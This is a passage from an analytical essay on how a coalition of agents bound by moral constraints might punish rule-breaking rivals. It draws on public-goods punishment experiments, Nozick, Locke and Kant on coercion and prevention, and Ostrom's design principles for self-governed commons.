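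This stability uses up 70 per cent of the gain from cooperation. Members who all cooperate and pay into the fund earn 1.3 units each, compared with 2 units if they cooperate without a fund and 1 unit if they stay out of the project. Peer punishment costs more than the fund only when there is more than one defector per group. A coalition that expects few violations may therefore prefer to punish case by case, provided it has some other way to keep its members willing to do so.

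Real players seem to respond to the same considerations. In laboratory games that offered both peer and pool punishment, players increasingly switched to the pool if it also punished those who didn't fund it. Otherwise, peer punishment prevailed, but cooperation was less stable.

Sigmund and colleagues' model is less encouraging for moral coalitions in one respect, because neither kind of punishment emerges unless players can stay out of the project. Players do best by defecting when most others cooperate, and by staying out when most others defect. Once most have left, a few cooperators can do well together, and punishers get another chance to establish themselves. If everyone has to take part, this cycle can't begin, and only defectors remain in the long run. A company can leave a market where its rivals bribe, but a state can't leave a contest in which its neighbours are conquering territory.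 A coalition in that position can't count on enforcement emerging through imitation and would have to organise it deliberately, before violators dominate.

The model also leaves out how members would set up the fund and who would restrain the people running it. These omissions matter more as the stakes rise, because a fund able to punish a great power would be about as powerful as one.

### What people will pay to punish

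The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter published the best-known experiment on peer punishment in 2002. *Altruistic punishment increases cooperation*, a Macmillan textbook summary, gives its main rules. Players in groups of four each received 20 money units and chose how much to put into a common pool, which grew before the players divided it equally. In one condition, a player could give up 1 unit to take 3 away from someone who had contributed little. At the end, players exchanged their units for real money.

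According to Sigmund, players played six rounds without punishment and six with it. They punished defectors even though they could not benefit if a defector reformed, because new groups formed after every round and nobody met the same player twice. Average contributions were slightly more than half of the endowment without punishment and close to 60 per cent with it. The difference grew over the rounds, as contributions declined without punishment and quickly rose to almost 100 per cent with it.

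Fehr and Gächter (1999) also found, in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, that players punished free riders at their own expense and for no material benefit. The further someone's contribution fell below the group's standard, the more heavily the others punished them. Because some people will pay to punish even when they expect nothing in return, the second-order free-rider problem is less severe among people than among agents who care only about their own earnings.

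However, Sigmund notes that average income was usually lower in rounds with punishment than in rounds without it. Early experiments often ended after six or ten rounds, when players had paid to establish cooperation but had benefited little from it. Sigmund and colleagues cite longer experiments in which cooperation became common, so players seldom needed to punish. The longer experiments are a better guide for a coalition meant to last decades, provided it survives the early losses.

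Cooperation also depends on how much punishers have to pay. *Cultural evolution in the laboratory* reports an experiment that followed contributions over several "generations" of players, starting with groups of 10 inexperienced players who contributed an average of about 45 cents each. When punishing cost 1 cent, contributions stayed high. At 2 cents, they fell at first but recovered after three or four generations. At 5 cents, they had fallen to a relatively low level after nine generations. A coalition that makes punishing less of a burden on its members, for example by sharing evidence or compensating those who lose trade, may therefore achieve more than one that only appeals to their sense of duty.

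The easiest way to punish violators is to condemn them publicly and do nothing else, but this sustains long-term cooperation less effectively than costly punishment (*Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment*). Withholding favours is more promising. Sigmund describes an experiment in which players alternated between a joint project and a game where they could give money to one another. They could punish a defector by refusing a gift, which saved them money. When they had this option, players used costly punishment less often and aimed it more precisely at defectors, and each use did more to raise contributions, but they did not stop using it altogether. For a coalition, refusing to deal with violators seems to work best alongside heavier penalties that members use sparingly.

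People may also choose a group partly because it punishes. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2006) let players decide each round whether to play with or without peer punishment, and concluded that sanctioning institutions have a competitive advantage. Sigmund and colleagues see this choice as an intermediate step towards pool punishment. A coalition could gain members in the same way if agents can see that life under its rules is better. But the agents it most needs to restrain have the least reason to join, because they profit from breaking those rules.

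### People who punish cooperators

Most of the early experiments took place in the United States and western Europe. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game with 1,120 university students in 16 cities, from Boston to Riyadh. Four players each received 20 tokens a round. Each token a player contributed to a group project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gained from a contribution while the contributor lost 0.6. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. A player could spend up to 10 tokens to punish each of the others, and every token spent took 3 from its target.

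Punishment had very different effects in different cities, as the average contributions for eight of them show.

| City | Without punishment (out of 20) | With punishment (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Without punishment, Melbourne had the lowest contributions of the 16 cities, but they almost tripled when players could punish. In Athens, Riyadh and Muscat, punishment brought no improvement. Overall, punishment raised cooperation in 11 cities, though the evidence was weak in some, and made no significant difference in the other five.

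The cities differed only slightly in how harshly players punished those who had contributed less than themselves. They differed much more in what Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment, which means punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some cities this was rare, while in others players punished generous contributors as harshly as free riders. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation of −0.90).

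Revenge explains part of this behaviour. Players who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishment in the next, even though nobody learned who had punished them. They may have guessed that the high contributors were responsible. Herrmann and colleagues suggest other motives, including a wish to dominate, resentment of people who make others look selfish, and suspicion of anyone who seems too generous. Some players may also have wanted to push a fellow contributor to give more. The experiment can't separate all of these motives.

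Antisocial punishment was harsher among students from countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. These are correlations across a small number of countries, and students do not represent whole societies. Still, they suggest that private punishment and effective public institutions support each other. Herrmann and colleagues add that the harm from antisocial punishment is another reason for modern societies to discourage revenge and leave punishment to the state.

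How much a moral coalition loses by enforcing a rule depends on whether violators think the rule is legitimate. An agent that accepts the rule may respond to a penalty by complying next time, while one that rejects it may see the penalty as an attack and retaliate against whoever follows the rule most visibly. Agents that follow the rule but have never punished anyone could then suffer for the coalition's actions. A common institution for punishing violators reduces this risk if violators direct their anger at it, but they may still blame the members who fund it.

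### Stakes that laboratory games leave out

In the 16-city experiment, every player received 20 new tokens at the start of each round regardless of earlier rounds, so no punisher became too poor to punish again and no defector became too strong for the others to punish. Competing firms and states, however, carry their gains and losses forward. Suppose that two states start with equal resources and both keep the rule, but the one that also punishes violators grows one percentage point a year more slowly. That gap would look negligible over ten rounds, but after a century the punishing state would have only about 37 per cent of the other's resources, which could decide which of the two survives.

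Laboratory players also can't destroy, conquer or expel one another. They usually punish anonymously and risk losing only some money. A government imposes sanctions openly, and its target may respond by cutting off fuel or sending an army. Experiments can show that people will give up part of a small stake to punish, but not that a government would risk its country's existence to do so.

*Altruistic Punishment and Between-Group Competition* (Rebers and Koopmans, 2012) found in an experiment that people were more willing to punish defectors in their own group when it was competing with another, while the punishment of cooperators did not change. An outside threat might similarly make members of a coalition less tolerant of those who leave the work to others. But this is punishment within a group, and a coalition also has to punish rivals outside it, some of which may be able to destroy the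 members that punish them.

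## What agents with moral constraints may do to violators

To punish a violator, a coalition has to take something from it, use force on it, shut it out, or threaten to do so. Its members' own moral constraints may forbid this. Members who refuse to kill can't execute a murderer, and members who refuse to hold anyone captive can't lock up a slaveholder. If they break a constraint to punish violators, they may defeat their rivals, but they will have escaped the competitive handicap by giving up the constraint, which each of them could have done without a coalition.

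Whether punishing a violator breaks a constraint depends partly on what the constraint forbids. A person who refuses to start a fight can still hit back, while one who refuses all violence can't. The answer also depends on whether the constraint limits what the agent does or sets a goal for the world as a whole.

### One violation to prevent five

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the American philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) uses the term "side constraint" for a limit on what an agent may do in pursuit of its goals. He contrasts side constraints with a "utilitarianism of rights", which aims to minimise the total number of rights violations, weighted by their seriousness, whoever commits them.

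To adapt one of Nozick's examples, suppose a mob will kill five people unless a sheriff hangs a man he knows is innocent. If the sheriff's goal is to minimize killings, he should hang the man. If he has a side constraint against killing innocent people, he may not hang him, because the constraint applies to the sheriff's own actions and the mob would commit the five killings. According to lecture notes on Nozick from Pomona College, the sheriff may save the five by any means that violates no constraint, such as hiding them, but he isn't required to.

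The same holds for a coalition. Second-order free riders, who follow the constraints but don't punish violators, have not violated any constraint themselves, so side constraints alone give them no reason to start punishing. A coalition that wants all its members to punish violators needs them to promise to do so.

Nozick defends refusing to commit one violation even when it would prevent five. He argues that people live separate lives, and that no larger social being exists that loses one part to save five others. The person sacrificed has only one life and gets nothing in return for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, this reply is too easy, because a utilitarian can want to minimise harm without believing in any such being. Nozick also leaves open whether side constraints still apply when keeping them would lead to "catastrophic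 moral horror". If they don't, and permanent defeat counts as such a horror, then a coalition that expects to lose permanently if it loses at all would be released from its constraints in the contests where they handicap it most dangerously.

Side constraints have a practical advantage that Nozick doesn't discuss. A rival that knows the coalition only wants to minimise killings can get it to kill almost anyone by threatening to kill two other people if it refuses. The threat is useless against a coalition that won't kill the innocent under any circumstances.

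### The case for coercing violators

A coalition that wants to use force must explain how coercing a violator differs from what its own constraint forbids. In the *Second Treatise of Government*, John Locke imagines people with no common government, living under a law of nature that forbids them to harm one another. He argues that such a law would be pointless if nobody could enforce it. Since these people are equals, if one of them may enforce the law, all of them may. An offender also endangers everyone, so everyone has a right to punish, although only the injured person has a right to reparation. Locke adds that the rulers of independent states are in this position towards one another, which would make the argument apply directly to a coalition of states.

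Locke allows only as much punishment as reparation and restraint require, but he says it should be severe enough to make the offence "an ill bargain to the offender". This standard is close to the condition for deterrence, so it allows very harsh penalties when detection is rare. Members who think such penalties disproportionate will want a ceiling. If the ceiling is twice the gain from a violation, the coalition has to detect at least half of all violations to deter them, because it can no longer make up for poor detection with harsher penalties.

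The strongest objection to Locke is one he raises himself, that people are bad judges in their own cases. They are lenient towards their friends, and anger makes them punish others too harshly. Locke agrees that government is the proper remedy, but adds that an absolute monarch is also only a man, and that without a monarch, someone who judges wrongly at least has to answer to the rest of mankind. This reply is hard to apply to a coalition of competitors, because its members gain whenever they convict a rival, and they no longer have to answer to anyone if they become stronger than everyone else combined.

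Nozick also sees practical problems with letting anyone punish. Sadists could race to be first, or an offender could arrange for a friend to punish him lightly. He considers whether the right to punish might belong to everyone jointly, which would favour a common institution over lone punishers. But people would then need a way to decide together, and he finds no neat account of how the right would work without a government.

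Immanuel Kant argues in *The Science of Right* that an action is right if it can coexist with everyone else's freedom under a universal law. A wrongful act hinders someone's freedom, and force that opposes it is "a hindering of a hindrance of freedom", so that force is consistent with freedom for all. If a slaveholder chains a woman to a wall, a rescuer who overpowers him and breaks the chain acts on the same principle that makes the chaining wrong. On this view, a coalition that frees slaves by force isn't making an exception to its moral constraint.

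However, Kant's argument may justify less than a coalition needs. In *Sanctions and Coercion*, Brecher and Hirsch (2025) distinguish physical force that stops a wrongful act from the threat of force in response to one, and they take Kant's argument to be about physical force only. The argument clearly covers the rescuer, but it is less clear that it covers a court that fines the slaveholder a year later, when the woman is already free, and deterrence relies on the threat of such penalties.

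On their reading, to coerce people by threats is to act as a lawmaker, and it isn't obvious who gave the coalition that role. In *Force and Freedom*, a study of Kant, Ripstein (2009) describes the general problem: whoever makes, applies and enforces a law is making a choice, and has to reconcile that power with the freedom of the people the law binds. Under Kant's idea of equality, nobody may bind others to more than they could bind him to in return. This provides a partial test, which a coalition fails if it exempts its own members from the penalty.

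The third argument is that wrongdoers forfeit some of their protection. Nozick sketches a view of morality as something like a contract, in which people who violate others' boundaries lose the right to have some of their own boundaries respected. A jailed kidnapper then can't complain about being confined as his victim could. Locke goes much further, writing that a murderer has declared war on all mankind, so anyone may destroy him like "a lion or a tiger". Brecher and Hirsch find a narrower view in Kant, in which violators lose protection only to the extent that they are violating someone's rights.

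Forfeiture doesn't settle how much punishment is allowed, and it explains only why the violator has no complaint. It might not release the coalition's members from their own moral constraints. If they refuse to torture because people have a right against it, they might accept that a torturer has lost that right. If they think nobody should ever torture, they would have to refuse even then. Nozick asks whether others may defend a follower of Gandhi by means the follower considers immoral. A coalition with pacifist members would face a similar question whenever it used force in their name.

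### Refusing to trade with a violator

A coalition can refuse to trade with a violator without relying on any of these arguments. Nozick observes that a restaurant may deserve your business because it is good and cheap, but it isn't entitled to your business, and you don't wrong it by eating elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a coalition can stop buying from a violator without claiming any right to punish. Kant holds that we must wrong no one even if this means avoiding all society, so he too treats withdrawal as always open to us. Pacifists can join a refusal to trade as fully as anyone else.

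Refusing to trade with a violator has two complications. A member that has signed a contract with the violator may have to break a promise to get out of it. Members whose constraints forbid breaking promises therefore have to wait until the contract ends, or include an exit clause when they sign. The coalition also controls only its own trade, so to turn back a neutral ship carrying grain to the violator, it has to use force against a crew that has done nothing except sell food.

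### Sanctions that hurt the violator's subjects

Suppose a ruler enslaves a minority, and the coalition blockades his ports until he frees them. Food runs short, and most of the people who go hungry are neither the ruler nor his friends. These people have broken no law of nature, hindered nobody's freedom and forfeited no rights, so the arguments for coercing violators don't apply to them.

Nozick distinguishes harming innocent people who shield an aggressor from harming innocent people to put pressure on him. If an aggressor straps innocent people to the front of his tanks, the defenders can't hit the tanks without hitting them. But if the defenders torture the aggressor's child to make him stop, they are harming someone who isn't shielding anybody. Nozick doesn't apply his theory to sanctions at this point, but the distinction helps to classify them. A blockade meant to starve people until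 their ruler gives in is like torturing the child, since it works through their suffering. A blockade that aims to keep out weapons but also delays food is more like firing at the tanks.

Agents who hold moral constraints strictly therefore have good reason to rule out deliberate starvation. They can be less sure about harming shields, because Nozick leaves open whether defenders may knowingly injure them and whether the shields may then fight back. Refusing to sell the ruler weapons is easier to defend than either kind of blockade, because it uses no force and its effect doesn't depend on anyone going hungry.

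A coalition might plead that its survival is at stake. Kant rejects this plea in the case of a shipwrecked man who pushes another off a plank to save himself. Kant thinks a court shouldn't punish the man, because he fears certain drowning more than a possible death sentence, so the law can't deter him. But the act is still wrong, because the victim had done him no harm.

A ruler who knows the coalition has this constraint can exploit it, for example by putting his weapons factories next to hospitals. The coalition then has a competitive handicap in enforcement as well, since a less scrupulous enemy would bomb the factories. It can still freeze the ruler's foreign bank accounts or bar his officials from travelling, but these measures may not be enough to stop him.

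### Force against an agent that never accepted the rule

Many violators will object that they never agreed to the coalition's rule. Locke argues that a state may punish a foreigner for a crime on its territory, even though its legislature has no authority over him, because everybody has the right to punish breaches of natural law. That right doesn't depend on the offender's consent. Kant doesn't require consent either, because a slaveholder restricts other people's freedom whether or not he agrees that this is wrong. But Kant also holds that nobody can demand, as a matter of right, that other people adopt the principle of respecting others' freedom as their own motive. The coalition may therefore force the slaveholder to let people go, but not to believe that slavery is wrong.

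These arguments work only for rules that bind people who haven't accepted them, and most coalitions probably think their own rules qualify. Locke says the law of nature is plain to any rational creature who studies it. Nozick is less hopeful. He notes that even libertarians, who agree about most things, disagree about whether copyright is legitimate, so two groups of them might fight over it.

A rough test based on Kant's principle is whether the forbidden act restricts someone else's freedom. Slavery plainly does. But a coalition that refuses to eat pork has no right to force outsiders to do the same, because eating pork doesn't restrict anyone else's freedom. Bribery is harder to classify because the builder and the minister both agree to the bribe, but the minister is selling a decision that belongs to the citizens.

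A competitor can also become bound by signing a treaty. Locke thinks promises bind even people who have no common government, and his example is a bargain between a Swiss and an Indian in the woods of America. If signatories agree to a penalty in advance, the coalition can impose it on them without first showing that the rule they broke is part of natural law. The coalition can still refuse to trade with competitors who haven't signed and who restrict nobody's freedom.

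### Stopping an agent before it violates

The hardest case is an agent that hasn't done anything wrong yet but seems certain to once it is strong enough. Locke allows people to fight before they are attacked if someone has shown, by word or action, a settled intention to kill them, or is trying to get them under his absolute power. So a rival that announces a plan to enslave its neighbours has already given them grounds to fight. Kant holds that someone who merely wishes to restrict another person's freedom hasn't yet done anything wrong.

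Nozick gives the most detailed account of when an agent may attack to prevent a future wrong. Suppose that country Y is growing stronger, and neutral experts put the chance that it will attack country X within ten years at 5 per cent. X may not attack Y to prevent this. Suppose instead that Y has started the countdown on a weapon that has a 5 per cent chance of working and will conquer X if it does. X may attack in self-defence. The probability is the same in both cases, but in the first, Y would still have to decide to do wrong. Nozick suggests that nobody may prohibit an act that would cause harm only if the agent made a further decision to do wrong.

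He sees that this could be ruinous for X, which may be too weak to resist by the time Y decides. He replies only that it isn't absurd to require X to wait. For a coalition whose rivals grow faster than it does, waiting may be the most damaging part of its constraint, because the coalition is strongest relative to them at the beginning, when it has the least justification for using force.

An agent built to violate might seem closer to the weapon than to the growing country. Nozick accepts that preventive restraint may seem legitimate for people whom we regard as mechanisms already set in motion, with no decision left to make. But those who restrain such people for protection must compensate them for the disadvantages. If a coalition locks up twenty agents and one of them would have gone on to violate, it owes compensation to all twenty. To show what supporters of preventive detention would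 have to pay for, Nozick imagines detention centres with resort hotels and recreational facilities, though he doesn't propose building them. He concludes that there is little, if any, room for preventive detention.

Wanting to do something is also different from being unable to refrain from it. Penalties can deter even an agent that values only growth, and an agent that can be deterred isn't a mechanism in Nozick's sense. A coalition has a motive to overlook this difference. As Brecher and Hirsch explain, Kant thinks that force against things without moral personality, such as stones and animals, needs no justification. A coalition that persuades itself that a dangerous rival is just a mechanism frees itself from nearly every constraint on how it treats that rival.

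Carlsmith is uneasy about prevention for a related reason. A coalition that destroys rivals while they are small will never find out which of them would have been harmless. He compares prevention to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children after hearing a prophecy that they would overthrow him.

A ban on creating dangerous agents has a better moral basis in some cases. Building an agent that can't refrain from killing is much like starting a countdown, because the builder has no further decision to make before it kills. The coalition can stop the builder without harming any agent that already exists. The argument is weaker if the builder gives the agent only a strong desire to grow, since the agent may never kill anyone. A ban also doesn't help against agents that already exist or that evolve without a builder.

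### Which constraints leave room for enforcement

A coalition whose members refuse only to start violence can still use most methods of enforcement. It can rescue victims, restrain violators in the act and, if Locke is right, punish them afterwards. Members who refuse to kill under any circumstances can still collect fines and run prisons, but they may be unable to stop an army. Members who reject all force can only refuse to trade with violators, give one another favourable terms and publicise what violators do.

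It is difficult to use force to uphold a constraint against lying. Kant thinks a lie violates someone's rights only if it directly deprives them of something that is theirs, as a false claim about a contract can. Other lies do not, because listeners are free not to believe them. On this view, a coalition could use force against fraud but not against propaganda or boasting. It could respond to those only by exposing them or refusing to deal with the liar.

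Members who won't lie also lose some ordinary methods of enforcement. They can't bluff, so they must be willing to carry out every threat they make. They can't go undercover with false names, which makes violations harder to detect. The coalition therefore needs to include a larger share of agents before violations stop benefiting violators.

A coalition may still prepare before anyone has broken the rule. Nozick's principle forbids attacking a country for growing stronger, and the same applies to a coalition. The coalition may recruit members, build its forces and watch its rivals, because none of this harms anyone unless the coalition later decides to do wrong.

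## What self-governed commons show about monitoring and sanctions

People in some farming villages and fishing towns have made their own rules for a shared resource and enforced them on one another, in a few cases for centuries. Like a moral coalition, they had to decide who would keep watch, how severely to punish violations, and who would pay for enforcement.

The users shared a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, forest, pasture or irrigation system. *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) defines such resources as those where whatever one user takes is no longer available to the others, and where keeping people out is difficult, though not always impossible.

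In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that people who share such a resource will ruin it. A herder who adds an animal to a common pasture gets the whole benefit of that animal but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, so every herder keeps adding animals. *The Drama of the Commons* (Dietz and Ostrom, 2002) explains that a user who holds back while the neighbours don't gives up the short-term benefit and sees the resource collapse anyway. Hardin later wrote that the only alternatives were private enterprise and socialism, and that people would need a coercive force outside themselves to avoid ruin.

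The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disputed this in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. Her version of Hardin's pasture has two herders. If both limit their herds, each makes a profit of 10. If both overgraze, each makes nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder makes 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder makes 1 more by overgrazing, whatever the other does, so both overgraze. If a government imposed a fine of 2 for overgrazing, a lone overgrazer would make only 9, so both would keep to the limit.

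The fine works only if the government knows who has overgrazed. Suppose it judges correctly 70 per cent of the time, fining 70 per cent of overgrazers but also 30 per cent of herders who kept to the limit. If the other herder keeps to the limit, a herder can now expect 9.4 from keeping to it too and 9.6 from overgrazing. Both overgraze again, and after fines each can expect −1.4, which is worse than having no government at all. Ostrom calculates that with a fine of this size, the government has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time.

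A coalition has the same problem. The earlier condition for deterrence, *qP* ≥ *g*, holds only if the coalition never punishes anyone who kept the rule. If it punishes the innocent with probability *x*, the condition becomes (*q* − *x*)*P* ≥ *g*, because someone who keeps the rule may be punished anyway. Heavier penalties can make up for poor information, but they also punish the innocent more heavily. With a fine of 5 and the same 70 per cent accuracy, both herders would keep to the limit, but each would still lose an average of 1.5 to mistaken fines.

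Ostrom's alternative is to let the herders write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. Neither herder will sign unless the contract leaves them better off, so each one's share of the enforcer's fee has to be less than the 10 they gain from the contract. The herders use the meadow year after year and can report violations themselves, whereas a government has to hire inspectors and make sure they do their jobs. Ostrom didn't think this would always work, since herders can misjudge how many animals the meadow will support, or their monitoring can break down. She claimed only that some users of a shared resource manage to stop overusing it, while others don't.

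### How the fishers of Alanya watched each other

Her first example is Alanya, on Turkey's southern coast, which had about 100 fishers. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best fishing spots, sometimes violently, and the competition had raised their costs. Members of the local cooperative began experimenting with ways to share the spots, and took more than a decade to settle on a system.

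Each September, Alanya's fishers listed everyone with a licence, whether or not they belonged to the cooperative. They also listed the fishing sites by name, spaced so that nets at one site wouldn't block the fish from reaching the next, and drew lots for their starting sites. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May, as the fish migrated back. This rotation gave everyone an equal chance at the best sites. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file last updated in 2025, there were 37 boats for 34 sites in 1983. The three boats that drew no site waited for the rotation to bring them in, so each boat would have been without a site about one day in twelve.

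A fisher with a poor site might be tempted to use a good one, but the boat assigned to the good site was sure to be there early. Its fisher had the most to lose from cheating and was willing to defend the site, by force if necessary. The others would help because they wanted the same protection on days when they had good sites. Only a few violations occurred, and the fishers settled them easily at the coffeehouse.

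In the deterrence condition, *q* was close to 1, so a mild penalty was enough. The arrangement also avoided most of the second-order free-rider problem, because fishers kept watch just by turning up at their own sites, which they wanted to do anyway.

A lottery like this may even be self-enforcing, meaning that each party does better by keeping the agreement than by breaking it, without outside authority. Kaivanto (2018) shows in *Lottery Allocation of Fishing Sites* that this holds where sites differ little in yield. As a simple illustration, suppose that two boats at the same site split the catch equally. A fisher whose own site yields 10 has no reason to intrude on a site that yields 15, because half of that is only 7.5. The same fisher would gain by intruding on a site that yields 30, so the others would need a penalty to prevent it.

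Alanya is limited as evidence because its rules divided up fishing spots but did not cap the catch. SES Library's contributors also found no later study of the fishery, so it is unclear how well the system lasted.

Moral violations are seldom this visible to someone who can stop them. A builder who loses a contract to a bribe doesn't see the bribe paid. An enslaved person witnesses the violation every day but usually has no power to end it and doesn't belong to the coalition. A coalition could try to reproduce what worked in Alanya by giving the injured party more access and power, for example by letting losing bidders inspect the winner's accounts.

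### Eight design principles

Ostrom and her colleagues at Indiana University collected case studies of shared resources, including long-lasting systems and failures. She spent weeks looking for specific rules that the long-lasting systems had in common but found none. The systems did share more general regularities, which she called design principles. She restated them in a chapter of *Property Rights and Land Policies*, edited by Ingram and Hong (2009).

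| Principle | What it does for enforcement |
|---|---|
| 1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Users can recognise outsiders and know whose restraint they depend on |
| 2. Rules fit local conditions, and users contribute in proportion to what they gain | Users who find the rules fair are more willing to keep them |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Users can correct rules that have stopped working |
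| 4. Monitors are users or answer to users | Those who keep the rules can trust that someone is checking on the rest |
| 5. Penalties start small and increase | A warning corrects mistakes without driving people away |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Disagreements about what a rule means don't destroy trust |
| 7. The government accepts the users' right to make rules | Users who lose a vote can't get officials to overturn the result |
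| 8. Large resources have several levels of organisation | Each level handles the problems it can see |

Boundaries matter because many people will restrain themselves only if they believe that others do too. If outsiders can take what they like, anyone who holds back loses out. People may not know about a boundary even when it is marked on a map. In a survey of one farming community beside Guatemala's Maya Biosphere Reserve, almost 80 per cent of the farmers knew nothing about the reserve or its boundaries. Ostrom welcomed a proposal to add that users must also be able to defend the resource against outsiders. For a moral coalition, a clear boundary would mean that every competitor knows whether the rule binds it and what counts as a violation.

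Two forests in Nepal illustrate why it matters whom the monitors answer to. At Jyalachitti, local users hired two guards, paid them through contributions from each household and supervised their work. At Dhulikhel, the local authorities paid the guards and the users had no part in supervising them. The Jyalachitti forest recovered considerably, while people were cutting too much timber at Dhulikhel by the end of the study. The two forests also differed in their rules and penalties, so the guards may explain only part of this. Elsewhere, governments took over forests where villagers had limited their own use for generations. Some couldn't employ enough foresters to enforce the new rules, and paid the ones they had so little that they commonly took bribes.

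Graduated sanctions puzzled Ostrom. She had studied policing for 15 years and knew the economic theory of deterrence, and by that theory the first penalty in many of these systems was far too small. She came to see it mainly as a way to inform people. Violators learn that others have noticed, which raises their estimate of the chance of being caught, and everyone else learns that the rule is still in force. In one Nepali village, a farmer who ignored a verbal warning about the irrigation rules could find his cow in a pen in the village centre. The council gave out the milk, the neighbours all knew whose cow it was, and the farmer had to pay a modest fee to get the cow back.

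Small first penalties also reduce the harm done when a coalition punishes someone by mistake. But they work best on agents who broke the rule by accident or who will keep it as long as others do. An agent that wants what the rule forbids can treat a mild first penalty as permission for one violation. If that violation is a massacre or the conquest of a neighbour, a heavier penalty for the second comes too late, so a coalition can safely use graduated sanctions only for violations it can tolerate happening once.

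Nested levels make monitoring easier. An irrigation system may have one set of rules for dividing water among its main branches and another for dividing it among the farmers along a single channel, and each group of farmers can watch its own channel. Similarly, each government in a coalition against bribery could police its own companies, so the coalition would have to watch a few dozen governments instead of many thousands of firms. The governments would still have to watch each other and enforce the rules at the highest level.

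### Talking and punishing in the laboratory

In the field, people who punish one another usually talk to one another too, so it is hard to tell which sustains cooperation. Ostrom and colleagues separated the two in a series of experiments with a shared resource. In some sessions, players could communicate, either once or repeatedly, but could not enforce what they agreed. In others, they could penalise one another but not communicate. In a third set, they communicated once and could then penalise one another repeatedly.

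*Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom's Nobel lecture, reports experiments in which anonymous, isolated players overused a shared resource. Communication alone reduced the overuse and raised the players' joint earnings. Penalties were less reliable, since some fell on players who had cooperated, though most fell on those who had overused the resource. The effect of communication conflicts with a common assumption in policy analysis. According to *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1999), much of that analysis assumes that resource users follow no norms and care only about immediate gains, in which case they would break any promise that nobody could enforce.

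*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes later experiments by researchers at Arizona State University and Indiana University, in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Communication was again more effective than penalties. This suggests that a coalition should negotiate with rivals before punishing them, at least when those rivals would also gain from a rule that everyone kept, as all the players in these experiments did.

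### Which principles held up

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies relevant to Ostrom's principles. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. The nine theoretical studies averaged only 2.33, which means much of the criticism came from abstract argument rather than field evidence.

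They also coded 77 individual cases. For each principle, they counted the successful and failed cases in which it was present, leaving out cases with too little information. They split three of the principles into two parts each.

| Principle | Present in successful cases | Present in failed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the users | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| Clear boundaries around the resource | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
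| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Benefits in proportion to contributions | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Users can help change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
| Monitors exist | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Quick, cheap dispute resolution | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| Government accepts users' right to organise | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
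| Nested levels | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

More than a third of the failed cases had monitors, but only one of the nine with enough information had monitors who answered to the users. Whom monitors answer to therefore seems to matter more than whether there are any. A coalition whose inspectors answer only to its strongest member would lack the feature with the strongest support in the review. Nested levels had the weakest support and were the only feature whose association wasn't statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

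These are correlations, and Cox and colleagues relied on what the original researchers wrote about each case. Cause and effect can also run in the other direction. A study of 95 village-managed forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble. Singleton and Taylor argue that successful groups could follow the principles only because they were already communities of mutually vulnerable people. If so, a coalition of rivals that copied the rules but lacked this mutual vulnerability might gain little from them.

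The requirement for clear boundaries drew the most criticism. Herders in the African Sahel, for example, have overlapping grazing zones and negotiate access as the need arises, which suits a region where rain falls in different places each year. A few studies also questioned whether close communities need sanctions. In one district of Zimbabwe, people preferred to negotiate a consensus about water rather than impose penalties. Cox and colleagues also accept the objection that the list is incomplete. Access to outside markets, for instance, can weaken cooperation by making people less dependent on the shared resource.

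### How rival powers differ from villagers

Users of a commons usually gain from a rule that binds them all. In Ostrom's example, two herders each earn a profit of 10 if both keep to the grazing limit and nothing if neither does. A state that grows rich from conquest doesn't gain from a rule against it. Ostrom acknowledged that powerful users who profit from the existing situation may block any change, and that the others may then need outside help, but the great powers have nobody outside their group to turn to.

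Agents with moral constraints also bargain from a weaker position than her herders. A herder who rejects the contract expects both herders to overgraze and make nothing, so signing is attractive even after paying the enforcer. Suppose one herder refuses on principle to overgraze, whatever the other does. The other already makes 11 without a contract, so he has no reason to sign one that offers less than 10. The principled herder can't threaten to overgraze in return and has to find another form of pressure.

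A village can also exclude people. Inshore fishers who had the right to keep others out were better able to regulate fishing and invest in the resource. A coalition can't expel a great power from the world, so the most it can do is shut violators out of its own markets and alliances. Mercatus Center's *Elinor Ostrom on the High Seas* treats it as an open question how far ideas from small, close-knit communities can guide governance of the open ocean.

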